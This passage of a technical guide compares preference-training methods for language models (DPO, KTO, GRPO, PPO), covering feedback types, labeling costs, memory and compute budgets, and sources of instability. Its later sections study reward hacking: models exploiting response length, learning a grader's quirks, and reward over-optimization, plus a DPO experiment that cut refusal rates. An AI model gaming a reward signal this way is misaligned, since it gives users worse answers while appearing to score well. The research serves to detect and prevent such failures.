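GRPO also came first for all four models when they reasoned before answering. But the methods that gained most in chat also lost most at following precise instructions. On IFEval, which uses programs to check requirements such as a word limit, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 70.8 after SFT, 71.2 after DPO, 62.5 after PPO and 61.2 after GRPO. DPO may have avoided this loss because it changed the model less. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like Tang and colleagues', would help settle this.

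Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, while Bhaskar and colleagues found that DPO performed much worse. The two groups used different reward models, prompts and settings, so a team can't tell from these results which ranking would hold for its own product. Both groups also used language models to judge most of the chat responses. These judges may share the reward model's biases, in which case the measured gains partly reflect agreement between the judge and the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a blind test with people on 50 prompts, but it compared models with and without reasoning, not training algorithms.

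### Refreshing the responses only now and then

For a small team, the most useful result is that semi-online training worked about as well as fully online training. On math, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. On chat, Arena-Hard scores rose with more frequent updates when GPT-4o was the judge, but showed no clear trend when the judge was an older GPT-4 model.

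Updating the generator less often makes training easier to run, because its weights stay fixed between updates and many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer. At the extreme, the team can use ordinary iterative DPO. Swamy and colleagues gained 10 points or more from one such round, so one or two rounds are a sensible first step before building a system that generates and trains at the same time.

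Much of the remaining work goes into generating pairs that teach the model little. Some methods discard such pairs before training, but only after generating and scoring every response. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DOTA, a method that aims to choose useful prompts first and generate responses only for those.

DOTA estimates how strongly a pair of responses would change the current model's weights, on the principle that a large gradient means the model hasn't yet learned that preference. Computing the gradient exactly requires running both the policy and the reference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two models stay close together in online training, so the reference model's term hardly matters. They replace the gradient with a ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the current model, which takes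 a single pass.

In tests on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut computation to about a third with no loss in quality across 13 tasks. The saving is relative to generating pairs for every available prompt, so DOTA still takes more computation than training on pairs the team already has. A large gradient can also mean the label is wrong. A team with a noisy grader should read a sample of the selected pairs to check that they aren't mostly the grader's mistakes.

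### When the grader is the weak point

Online training depends much more on the grader than offline training does. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, provides a counterexample to the results above. It compared the two approaches on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model throughout and its scores fluctuated more.

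The suggested cause is reward over-optimization. Offline training is less prone to it because the reward model labels a fixed set of responses only once. The improvements were small even offline, and the experiment doesn't prove that over-optimization was responsible. But the explanation fits Shi and colleagues' theory, and a team working in a language or specialty that its reward model barely covers should take the risk seriously.

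Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much the reward model matters by training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO against three reward models of the same size. The chat average rose from 7.1 after SFT to 32.1 with their usual reward model and 33.1 with its successor, but only to 8.8 with ArmoRM, another popular reward model. Switching to ArmoRM lowered the average more than switching from GRPO to DPO did. A team with a mediocre reward model and a month available should improve the reward model before building an online pipeline.

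### When to expect online training to pay

Online training is most likely to be worth the work when the stored pairs differ from what the model now writes, and when someone can recognize a good response much more easily than write one. Long answers and tasks with many steps fit this description better than short labels or one-line replies. The grader must also stay accurate as the responses change. The case for online training is weakest when the model lacks knowledge, because its own responses won't supply it, and when the stored pairs are recent, plentiful and from the same model.

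A team can test most of this before committing to it:

1. Train with DPO on the stored pairs. This model is the baseline.
2. Sample 16 responses from the baseline to each of several hundred real prompts, and have the grader pick the best one.
3. Ask people to compare the grader's pick with another of the 16 chosen at random, without telling them which is which.
4. If people prefer the grader's pick clearly more than half of the time, build new pairs from the grader's best and worst responses and train one more round on them.
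5. As a control, train the baseline for the same number of extra steps on the stored pairs.
6. Ask people to compare the two resulting models on prompts that neither has seen.

Step 3 needs no further training and can end the experiment early. If people choose the grader's pick only about half of the time, the grader is no better than chance at identifying the better of the model's current responses, and training against it would mostly teach the model the grader's quirks. This can happen even if the grader scores well on the stored pairs, since those responses may be quite different from the current ones.

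The result of step 6 matters most. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a win rate of 60% but not one of 53%. People should grade this final test, or at least a different model from the one that supplied the labels. The team should also check whether the winner's responses are simply longer, and compare how far each model has moved from the baseline.

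If the new round beats the control, the team can repeat it with fresh responses until the gains stop. Updating the generator more often is worth trying only if later rounds keep beating the control. If the control does just as well, the model could still improve by training on the stored pairs, and the team can get the same gain without generating new responses.

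## What feedback and computation each method needs

A team can use a method only if it has enough hardware and the kind of feedback the method requires. Feedback usually limits the choice more, because a team can rent GPUs within a day but may wait months for its users to produce enough ratings. The team can often convert one kind of feedback into another, but each conversion adds an assumption or discards information.

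### Matching feedback to a method

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) sorts methods by whether they learn from single responses, pairs or groups. The table instead sorts them by what a product team is likely to have.

| Feedback | Direct use | Common conversion | What the conversion assumes or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | SFT | Pair each one with the model's own response, marked as rejected | Assumes that the demonstration is better |
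| Preference pairs | DPO and its variants, or a reward model | Keep the chosen responses for SFT | Loses what to avoid |
| Thumbs up or down | KTO | Train a model to predict the clicks and use it as a grader | Learns who clicks as well as what is good |
| Edits to the model's drafts | SFT on the edited versions | Mark the draft as rejected and the edited version as chosen | Treats every change as an improvement |
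| A checkable outcome | GRPO or RLOO | Pair a response that passes with one that fails | Loses how often the model succeeds |
| Only a written policy | A prompt | Have a language model judge responses against the policy | Adds the judge's errors |

Preference pairs can be made by labeling demonstrations as chosen and the model's own responses as rejected, as long as the demonstrations are clearly better. As the model improves, more of these pairs will have the worse response labeled as chosen, and the dataset will contain nothing to indicate which pairs are wrong.

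When people correct the model's drafts as they use a product, the team can collect preference pairs without asking for feedback. Each pair consists of the draft and the edited version, which share most of their text, so the differences show which words the editor objected to. In DPO, the text before the first change cancels out of the loss because it has the same probability in both versions. But editors also add facts that the model couldn't have known, such as the date of yesterday's phone call with the customer. Training on such additions teaches the model to make up dates, so the team should remove those edits first.

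Checkable outcomes convert well into preference pairs, and DPO on such pairs matched GRPO on math in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. But a single pair of one passing and one failing response doesn't show how difficult the problem was, whereas GRPO's advantages reflect difficulty. If one response in eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, and if seven in eight pass, each gets 0.38.

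Some feedback is more detailed than the method can use. Song points out that if experts mark the step where each solution went wrong but the team stores only an overall score, training can no longer penalize the particular error. Conversely, if a method needs a score for each step, a thumbs-down on the whole solution can't provide those scores without further assumptions.

### Turning ratings into pairs and pairs into ratings

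Suppose a judge scores four responses to a prompt 9, 8, 5 and 2. A common recipe marks the best response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. DPO then treats a pair scored 9 and 8 the same way as a pair scored 9 and 2.

How much it matters that DPO ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores depends on where the scores come from. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) used one dataset scored by GPT-4, where small gaps seemed to reflect real differences, and another scored by people's votes, where they might not. On the vote-based data, the DPO model did worse than the SFT model it started from. The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO can strongly favor a response that is only marginally better than the alternative, or slightly worse. The paper's method trains toward a probability that depends on the gap, so a near-tie might get a target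 of 55% and a clear win 95%. A team can get some of the same protection by dropping near-ties from the data, which requires no new code.

When a dataset has four scored responses per prompt, training on only two of them wastes labels. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) presents PRO, which can learn from scores directly. Training a Mistral 7B model on all four responses instead of two raised its truthfulness score from 45.9 to 49.5 and a science score from 30.8 to 32.8, though its scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

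Training on single ratings instead of pairs seems to reduce performance only slightly. To get single ratings for KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair and labeled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. They call this assumption naive, since both responses may be good or both bad. Still, with β tuned for each method on the same data, *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* reports length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 17.4% for KTO and 18.4% for DPO, which trains on pairs. KTO did better on precise instructions, scoring 25.7 against DPO's 19.2.

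In those experiments, KTO was trained on both a good and a bad response to every prompt, which real ratings rarely include. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore also used KTO to train a Mistral 7B model on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own responses, while a model trained with DPO on all the pairs won 60%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the two methods appear to have tied, even though KTO used much less data.

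### Unbalanced thumbs

Users rarely click thumbs-up and thumbs-down equally often. The usual evidence that KTO can handle this imbalance is a 2024 test by Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which KTO beat DPO even after they removed up to 90% of the good responses from its training data. They compensated by weighting each remaining good response 13.3 times as heavily as a bad one.

In a later and harsher test, *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* discarded 99% of either the good or the bad responses in a dialogue dataset, then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the rest. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's chosen responses. The paper's method, PRO, has an extra setting, α, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

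| Training data | KTO | PRO, initial α | PRO, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of good responses, all bad ones | 22.6% | 5.6% | 57.2% |
| All good responses, 1% of bad ones | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.6% |

Both methods worked with few bad responses, but with few good ones, both at first produced repetitive, meaningless text, and raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't fix it. The description of the test mentions changing β but not KTO's weights, although by Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule each good response should have counted 100 to 150 times as much as a bad one. The result may therefore show only that KTO fails at this level of imbalance without reweighting. It still suggests that a team whose product collects mostly complaints should look for more good responses, such as edited drafts, before training on the complaints.

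Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that KTO give good responses more weight than bad ones, unless avoiding bad output matters most. On balanced data, halving the weight of good responses cut one model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, while doubling it cut the score to 45.3. Guides to KTO often get the weighting backward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues from people's aversion to losses that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, and Song describes KTO as working that way.

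### Why users' ratings are a biased sample

Reweighting imbalanced feedback doesn't correct for bias in who clicks. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 responses are good. If 2% of users click after a good response and 10% click after a bad one, the team receives 18 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, so only 64% of the responses appear to be good.

If the team knew the click rates, it could divide the click counts by them. Each thumbs-up would stand for 50 responses and each thumbs-down for 10, which recovers the true counts of 900 and 100. To estimate the rates, the team can have people label a few hundred randomly chosen conversations, including those without a click. But the rates also vary with the kind of user and request, and no weighting can recover the views of people who never click. Users may also click thumbs-down on a correct refusal, or thumbs-up on flattering advice that turns out badly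 a week later.

Volunteers' votes also made up the worst dataset in Ivison and colleagues' comparison. Ratings are most useful for finding requests the model handles badly, so that the team can collect careful labels for those requests instead of training on the ratings.

### How many examples

Most of the benefit seems to come from the first several thousand examples. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, datasets at least ten times larger added little or nothing.

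A small team can measure how many preference pairs it needs instead of relying on published figures. It can buy a few thousand pairs, train separate models on a quarter, half and all of them, and compare the three models on real requests. If going from half to all the pairs makes no visible difference, more pairs of the same kind probably won't either, though pairs from new kinds of request might still help.

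### What label noise does

The Bradley-Terry model shows how random errors affect training. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and each label has a chance ε of being wrong. The share of labels that favor A is then:

ε + (1 − 2ε) · p

If the true preference for a response is 90% and the labeling error rate, ε, is 20%, that response wins 74% of the labels, and the reward gap that fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 1.05. Random errors pull every preference toward 50%, but they don't reverse it if ε is below one half, so more data can make up for them. When preferences are nearly even, reaching the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

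InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If random error caused every disagreement, each labeler would have been right about 84% of the time, and OpenAI would have needed 2.2 times as many labels as it would from perfect labelers. This is only a rough guide, because some of the disagreement must have come from real differences in taste.

The same arithmetic helps a team decide whether to label each pair several times. A majority vote of three such labelers would be right 93% of the time. It would triple the cost of each pair but provide only about 1.6 times as much information, so labeling three different pairs once each is better for training data. Repeated labels are worth paying for in the test set, where each pair affects the final decision.

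Changing the loss seems to do little to correct for noisy preference labels. In Li's comparison of DPO variants, conservative DPO, which assumes that some labels are wrong, averaged 50.7% on grade-school math, compared with 49.8% for plain DPO, a gap well within the variation between runs. But the preference pairs came from math problems with known answers, so there may have been little noise to correct.

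Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because more data makes the model learn them more reliably. Song lists three that affect language models used as judges, which tend to favor responses from their own model family, longer responses, and whichever response comes first. A team can address family bias by using a judge from a different developer than the models that wrote the responses. To address order bias, it can show the judge every pair in both orders and drop the pairs where the judge's choice changes. Length bias is harder to address because the longer response is sometimes better, but the team can check on a sample whether the judge picks the longer response more often than people do.

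### What labels cost

Labeling prices depend heavily on the task, so this example uses assumed figures to show the scale. If a labeler costs $40 an hour and takes three minutes per comparison, each label costs $2 and 10,000 labels cost $20,000. Vendors' fees, specialist knowledge and wasted early batches add to that cost, which is how a small contract can reach the $500,000 that Lambert describes.

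Suppose a judge model reads 1,500 tokens for each pair, including the policy, and writes 200 tokens of reasoning. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, one judgment costs 1.25 cents. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that, so 10,000 pairs cost $250, an eightieth of the price of human labels.

At those prices, it makes sense to have the judge label everything and people label a sample. Human labels for 500 pairs would cost $1,000 and show how often the judge disagrees with people and whether the disagreements are systematic. If the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and its errors show no pattern, buying more human labels for training is hard to justify. Some of the money saved should go toward human labels for the final test, because the judge's own labels can't be used to detect its biases.

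### What OpenAI and Amazon recommend

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI both publish short guides that match methods to tasks. AWS's *Customization techniques* tells customers to choose a method based on the data they have and the behavior they want. OpenAI's guide lists typical uses.

| Method | OpenAI: best for | AWS: best for |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Classification, nuanced translation, a specific format, failures to follow instructions | A specific style, format or domain knowledge |
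| DPO | Summaries that focus on the right things, tone and style in chat | Human preferences, avoiding undesirable outputs |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Complex specialist tasks, such as medical diagnosis or finding relevant case law | Factual accuracy or subjective quality |

OpenAI and AWS agree on formats but disagree on style, for which OpenAI recommends DPO and AWS recommends SFT. The better choice depends on what data the team has or can easily collect. A company with a thousand letters in its house style should use SFT to train the model to imitate them. If nobody can describe the right tone but everyone recognizes it, comparisons for DPO are easier to collect.

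The more important disagreement is about whether reinforcement fine-tuning suits subjective tasks. OpenAI advises using it only when experts agree on the ideal output, which excludes most questions of taste. AWS accepts a language model as the grader and recommends the method for subjective quality. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model's answers got worse in several ways even as their rubric scores rose, which supports OpenAI's stricter advice.

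The December 2026 version of OpenAI's guide no longer lists reinforcement fine-tuning, and OpenAI is closing its other fine-tuning methods too. AWS still offers SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning, along with reinforcement learning for agents that take many steps. Customers who train LoRA adapters can run SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. Neither guide mentions training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which many products already collect. A team that wants to use KTO, which trains on such ratings, will probably have to do the training itself on a model whose weights it has.

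### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

Training with AdamW, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The optimizer also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of the gradient, at 4 bytes each. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen.

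The figures in the right-hand column of the table are for a LoRA adapter of rank 16 (a measure of the adapter's size) on every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The adapter has about 42 million parameters, which take 0.7 GB of memory to train.

| Method | Models in memory | Full training | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SimPO, ORPO | Policy | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| DPO, KTO | Policy, reference model | 144 GB | 17 GB |
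| GRPO with an 8B reward model | Policy, reference model, reward model | 160 GB | 33 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model, reference model, reward model | 288 GB | 49 GB |

LoRA removes the need for a separate reference model if the original weights are the intended reference, because switching the adapter off restores them. If a team has trained an adapter with SFT and wants to continue with DPO, it should first merge that adapter into the original weights. The PPO figure assumes that the value model has its own copy of the weights. Sharing one copy between the policy and the value model would save another 16 GB.

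DPO's memory use can also drop to 128 GB without LoRA if the team computes the reference model's scores in advance. That takes one pass over the data and adds one number per response, or under a megabyte for 100,000 pairs. Song's table for teams with little memory lists DPO with SimPO and ORPO as methods that need no reference model, which is true of DPO only after this step. Computing the scores in advance is more awkward for KTO because its baseline also uses reference scores for mismatched prompts and responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a team can set the baseline to zero if it has already run SFT on the same good responses. They also tried KTO with no reference model, which scored 47.5 on grade-school math, against 53.5 for standard KTO and 40.0 for DPO.

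Online methods can't compute reference scores in advance because the responses don't exist yet, but they can save memory by using fewer models. Li ran GRPO without a KL penalty, which removed the need for a reference model. When a program grades the responses, this version needs 128 GB of memory, the same as SFT.

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results kept for computing gradients. Activation memory grows with batch size and response length, and a batch of DPO pairs holds twice as many responses as a KTO batch with the same number of examples. A team can reduce this memory use with smaller batches or by recomputing some results, but training then takes longer. Two 80 GB GPUs would have no room for activations under GRPO, because its 160 GB total would already fill them.

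The totals also leave out memory for the generation engine, the separate software that generates responses quickly in online training. It usually holds its own 16 GB copy of the policy, plus a cache of every token generated so far. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so generating 64 responses of 8,000 tokens at once takes another 67 GB. LoRA doesn't shrink the cache, which for long responses can take more memory than everything else in a LoRA run.

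### Why generation dominates the cost of online training

Generation is slow because the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for each new token. An H100 GPU reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so reading 16 GB of weights takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, and generating a 1,000-token response takes at least 4.8 seconds. Training on that response is faster because the GPU can process its tokens together. It takes about 4.8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, or 0.16 seconds at 300 trillion operations per second. In this example, generation is 30 times slower than training, though it needs only a third of the arithmetic. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* gives a usual range of 10 to 100 times.

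Generating many responses together narrows the gap because they share each read of the weights, but cache memory limits how many can be generated at once. Responses also differ in length, and the slowest can delay an update that needs the whole group, as NVIDIA (2026) explains in a post about its own software for this problem. If one response in a hundred takes ten times as long as usual, a batch of 512 will almost certainly contain at least one such response, and most of the GPUs will sit idle until it finishes.

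In a November 2026 talk, Lambert showed a Microsoft AI chart of how long responses take in practice, covering a million attempts from one day of a production run. The times include any tool use.

| Task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Math and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
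| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If a run of 500 updates waited for one median attempt before each update, it would spend 17 hours waiting on instruction-following tasks and 32 days on software engineering tasks. Large systems avoid this by letting the generators continue with slightly old weights while the trainer updates them. A team that wants better single replies is at the faster end of the table, and a small model giving short answers should be much faster than Microsoft's.

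Measurements from small runs show the same imbalance. Li's project used about 235 GPU-hours for about 240 runs, or about one hour per run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO took about six times as long as SFT and ran on two GPUs instead of one, so it used about twelve times the GPU-hours. It scored 3.6 points higher on grade-school math. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods and did slightly worse than the best of them. The larger model solved enough problems on its own to give GRPO correct answers to reinforce.

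Developers of large models now devote most of their reinforcement learning hardware to generation. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 GPUs to generate responses and 768 to update the weights. *RLAX* (2025) reports a 12.8% gain in a 32-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, after 12 hours and 48 minutes on 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. That comes to about 13,000 chip-hours.

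*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the GPU-hours used for reinforcement learning and pretraining in three models. Reinforcement learning used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), more than 1.7 times as many for Reflection's Beam (October 2026), and an estimated four times as many for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small (November 2026). Beam's reinforcement learning run produced over 100 million attempts in about 7.1 million GPU-hours, so each attempt took at most about four GPU-minutes on average, including its share of the training.

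Using a language model as the grader adds a cost that a test suite almost entirely avoids. At the prices assumed for labels, scoring a 1,000-token response with 200 tokens of reasoning costs one cent. Grading the 24,000 attempts per task in GEPA's comparison with GRPO would then cost $240 per task, or several times that if the grader checked each rubric item separately.

### Engineering effort

Li's whole project cost about $700 in GPU time, less than many companies pay for two days of an engineer's work. For a small team, the engineering time needed to build and monitor the training system therefore often costs more than the GPU time.

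Offline methods need little infrastructure. The team prepares a data file, runs one training program and tests the resulting weights. Online training needs a generator, a grader and a trainer that run together, and the generator must receive new weights after each update. NVIDIA lists further jobs, such as rerouting requests when a machine fails and avoiding reprocessing the same long prompt for every response. Lambert describes reinforcement learning for the largest models as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput.

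Agents are harder to train because each attempt also needs a working environment. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that one training batch can trigger tens of thousands of simultaneous tool calls, each needing a safe place to run code and a fast response. Existing agents may also use their own complicated frameworks to manage tools and context. Microsoft Research's *Agent Lightning* (2026), a framework of about 3,500 lines, connects such agents to reinforcement learning so that teams don't have to rebuild them.

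LoRA simplifies the engineering as well as reducing memory use. In full training, the trainer has to send 16 GB of new weights after each update to every machine that generates responses. Dirhoussi (2026), in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*, describes sending only the adapter, which is a few megabytes at rank 1. An adapter that small can pass through ordinary shared storage, so the trainer and the generators can run as separate rented jobs without a fast network between them.

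A team can also pay a provider to run the system. The team can then use only the models and methods the provider offers, and the provider may withdraw the service, as OpenAI is doing. The preference pairs, test prompts and grader will still be useful afterward if the team keeps its own copies.

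## How training becomes unstable and how to prevent it

Estimates of memory and GPU time assume that a run works the first time. Practitioners often call DPO stable and PPO unstable, but "stable" can mean that a run doesn't collapse, that repeated runs produce similar models, or that the trained model behaves well on prompts unlike its training data.

A method can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. In one experiment described below, DPO's loss fell as expected, but the model began to comply with the harmful requests it was being trained to refuse. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, PPO did badly at first but did best after tuning. Repeatability is a separate matter. DPO runs in Li's experiments differed by about 2 points from seed to seed, but they could all have shared the same fault.

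### Likelihood displacement

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, as it did in the worked pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient to explain where the lost probability goes.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and stores a list of the same length, W, for each token. The inner product W·h is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If both responses are one token long, the gap between their log-probabilities is (W_chosen − W_rejected)·h. Training widens this gap by moving h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. Anything the two tokens' lists have in common cancels out of that direction, and any other token whose W points the same way also gets a higher score.

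Suppose each word's list has only two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how casual it is. The team prefers "No" to "Never", so a training step moves h by (0, 1).

| Token | W | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 60% | +1 | 42% |
| Never (rejected) | (2, −1) | 10% | −1 | 1% |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | 30% | +2 | 57% |

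The model is now 44 times as likely to answer "No" as "Never", up from 6 times, but its most likely answer is "Yes". Both words in the pair are negative, so training on the pair does nothing to keep the model's answer negative. Real training also adjusts W, which pushes up the chosen token's probability, so that probability doesn't always fall.

Razin and colleagues observed displacement, where the preferred response becomes less likely during training, in real models trained on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of it went to variants such as "yes".

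The only goal of training in the safety experiment was to make two models refuse harmful requests, most of which they already refused. For each request, the researchers sampled two responses and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a ranking model picked the better one. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

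For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity score called CHES. Let H be the sum of h over all the positions in a response. Then:

CHES = H_chosen · H_rejected − H_chosen · H_chosen

A high score predicts strong displacement. Computing the score takes one pass over the data. On subsets of 512 pairs, it correctly ranked how severe the displacement was, while the number of edits between the two responses did not.

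A team should track the average log-probability of the chosen responses, but a fall alone isn't enough reason to stop training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that win rates first rose as this log-probability fell, and dropped only later. So the team also has to sample responses and count the behavior it cares about, such as refusals.

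The most effective remedy was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but that still discards most of the data. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop while keeping every pair, but it increased refusals less. A filter that is easier to apply keeps only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a filter like this made the model safer but much less helpful.

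### Labels that always agree

When DPO treats a preference label as certain, training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. With β at 0.1, the model predicts the labeler's choice with 99% confidence only when that gap reaches 46, which means the odds between the responses have shifted by a factor of about 10²⁰ relative to the reference model. Raising the confidence by one more percentage point to fit a label that was never that certain can therefore change the model a lot.

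IPO's fixed target is the usual remedy, and some evidence beyond its inventors' toy problems supports it. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss at seven values of β. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline in quality. The drawback is that IPO also stops early on pairs where the preference really is overwhelming. The team can monitor the gap between the log-ratios, which should level off. If it keeps growing while sampled responses get no better, the team can stop training or raise β.

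### Length bias

If labelers prefer longer answers slightly more often than not, a model can learn that length itself is good. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone explained DPO's implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when a higher β held the model closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, learns the simplest feature first. Raising β to prevent other problems may therefore make length bias worse.

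Length bias can also favor short answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy, since a short summary has fewer chances to be wrong. Filtering can introduce length bias as well. In pairs with low unadjusted CHES scores, the chosen response tends to be the longer one, so Razin and colleagues adjusted the score.

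A model may be exploiting length if its average response length drifts away from the starting model's and its win rate shrinks when the judge sees only answers of similar length. A team can match lengths within pairs, as the Olmo 3 developers did, or add a length penalty. Matching discards pairs in which the longer answer was better because it said more. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, a length penalty raised the length-corrected win rate, but the penalized model still got worse with too much optimization, and at small KL divergences it did worse than the model without the penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models keep exploiting length unless training separates it from content quality.

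### Reward over-optimization

Measuring how far a team can trust a reward model takes far more labels than people can affordably provide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized a policy against those, and checked the results with the gold model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true gain followed:

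best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models gave higher peaks. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to data with N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

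Gao and colleagues also found that the commonly used KL penalty acted like early stopping. It changed where a run ended up but didn't improve the true score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same progress, so a safe KL limit for one method isn't necessarily safe for another.

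DPO follows a similar curve even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted win rates from DPO and its relatives well. Runs with a loose KL constraint peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then declined. The training loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly both had little relation to the win rate. A team that saves only the final checkpoint of a DPO run may therefore keep one of the worst without being able to tell from the usual training charts.

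More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derived an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't help. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only about 0.7 nats.

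The measured peaks closely fit the square root of log M, but a plain logarithm fit equally well for the smallest reward model, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy. Their limit shows where gains end but not how quickly quality falls afterward.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show whether it will remain reliable when a policy is optimized against it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds. The models' test accuracies were within about a point of one another, but on both summaries and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reinforcement learning against one model increased the disagreement.

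A team can watch for over-optimization by scoring the policy's responses with a second reward model that isn't used in training, preferably one built on a different base model. If the training score keeps rising and the second score doesn't, it is time to stop training and have people compare checkpoints. Averaging several reward models during training also reduces over-optimization. But five frozen 8-billion-parameter models need 80 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for one, and averaging doesn't correct errors they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue models still learned to overuse a formulaic answer format.

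### Loss of diversity

Training can also make a model give nearly the same answer every time, and the KL penalty may not prevent this. Suppose a model has ten equally good and equally likely answers to a prompt, and the grader scores one of them half a point higher. With β at 0.1, the exact solution to the standard objective multiplies that answer's odds by e⁵, or about 148, so the model gives it 94% of the time. The KL divergence for this prompt is only about 2 nats, which would look normal on a chart. With β at 0.5, the model would give the favored answer 23% of the time.

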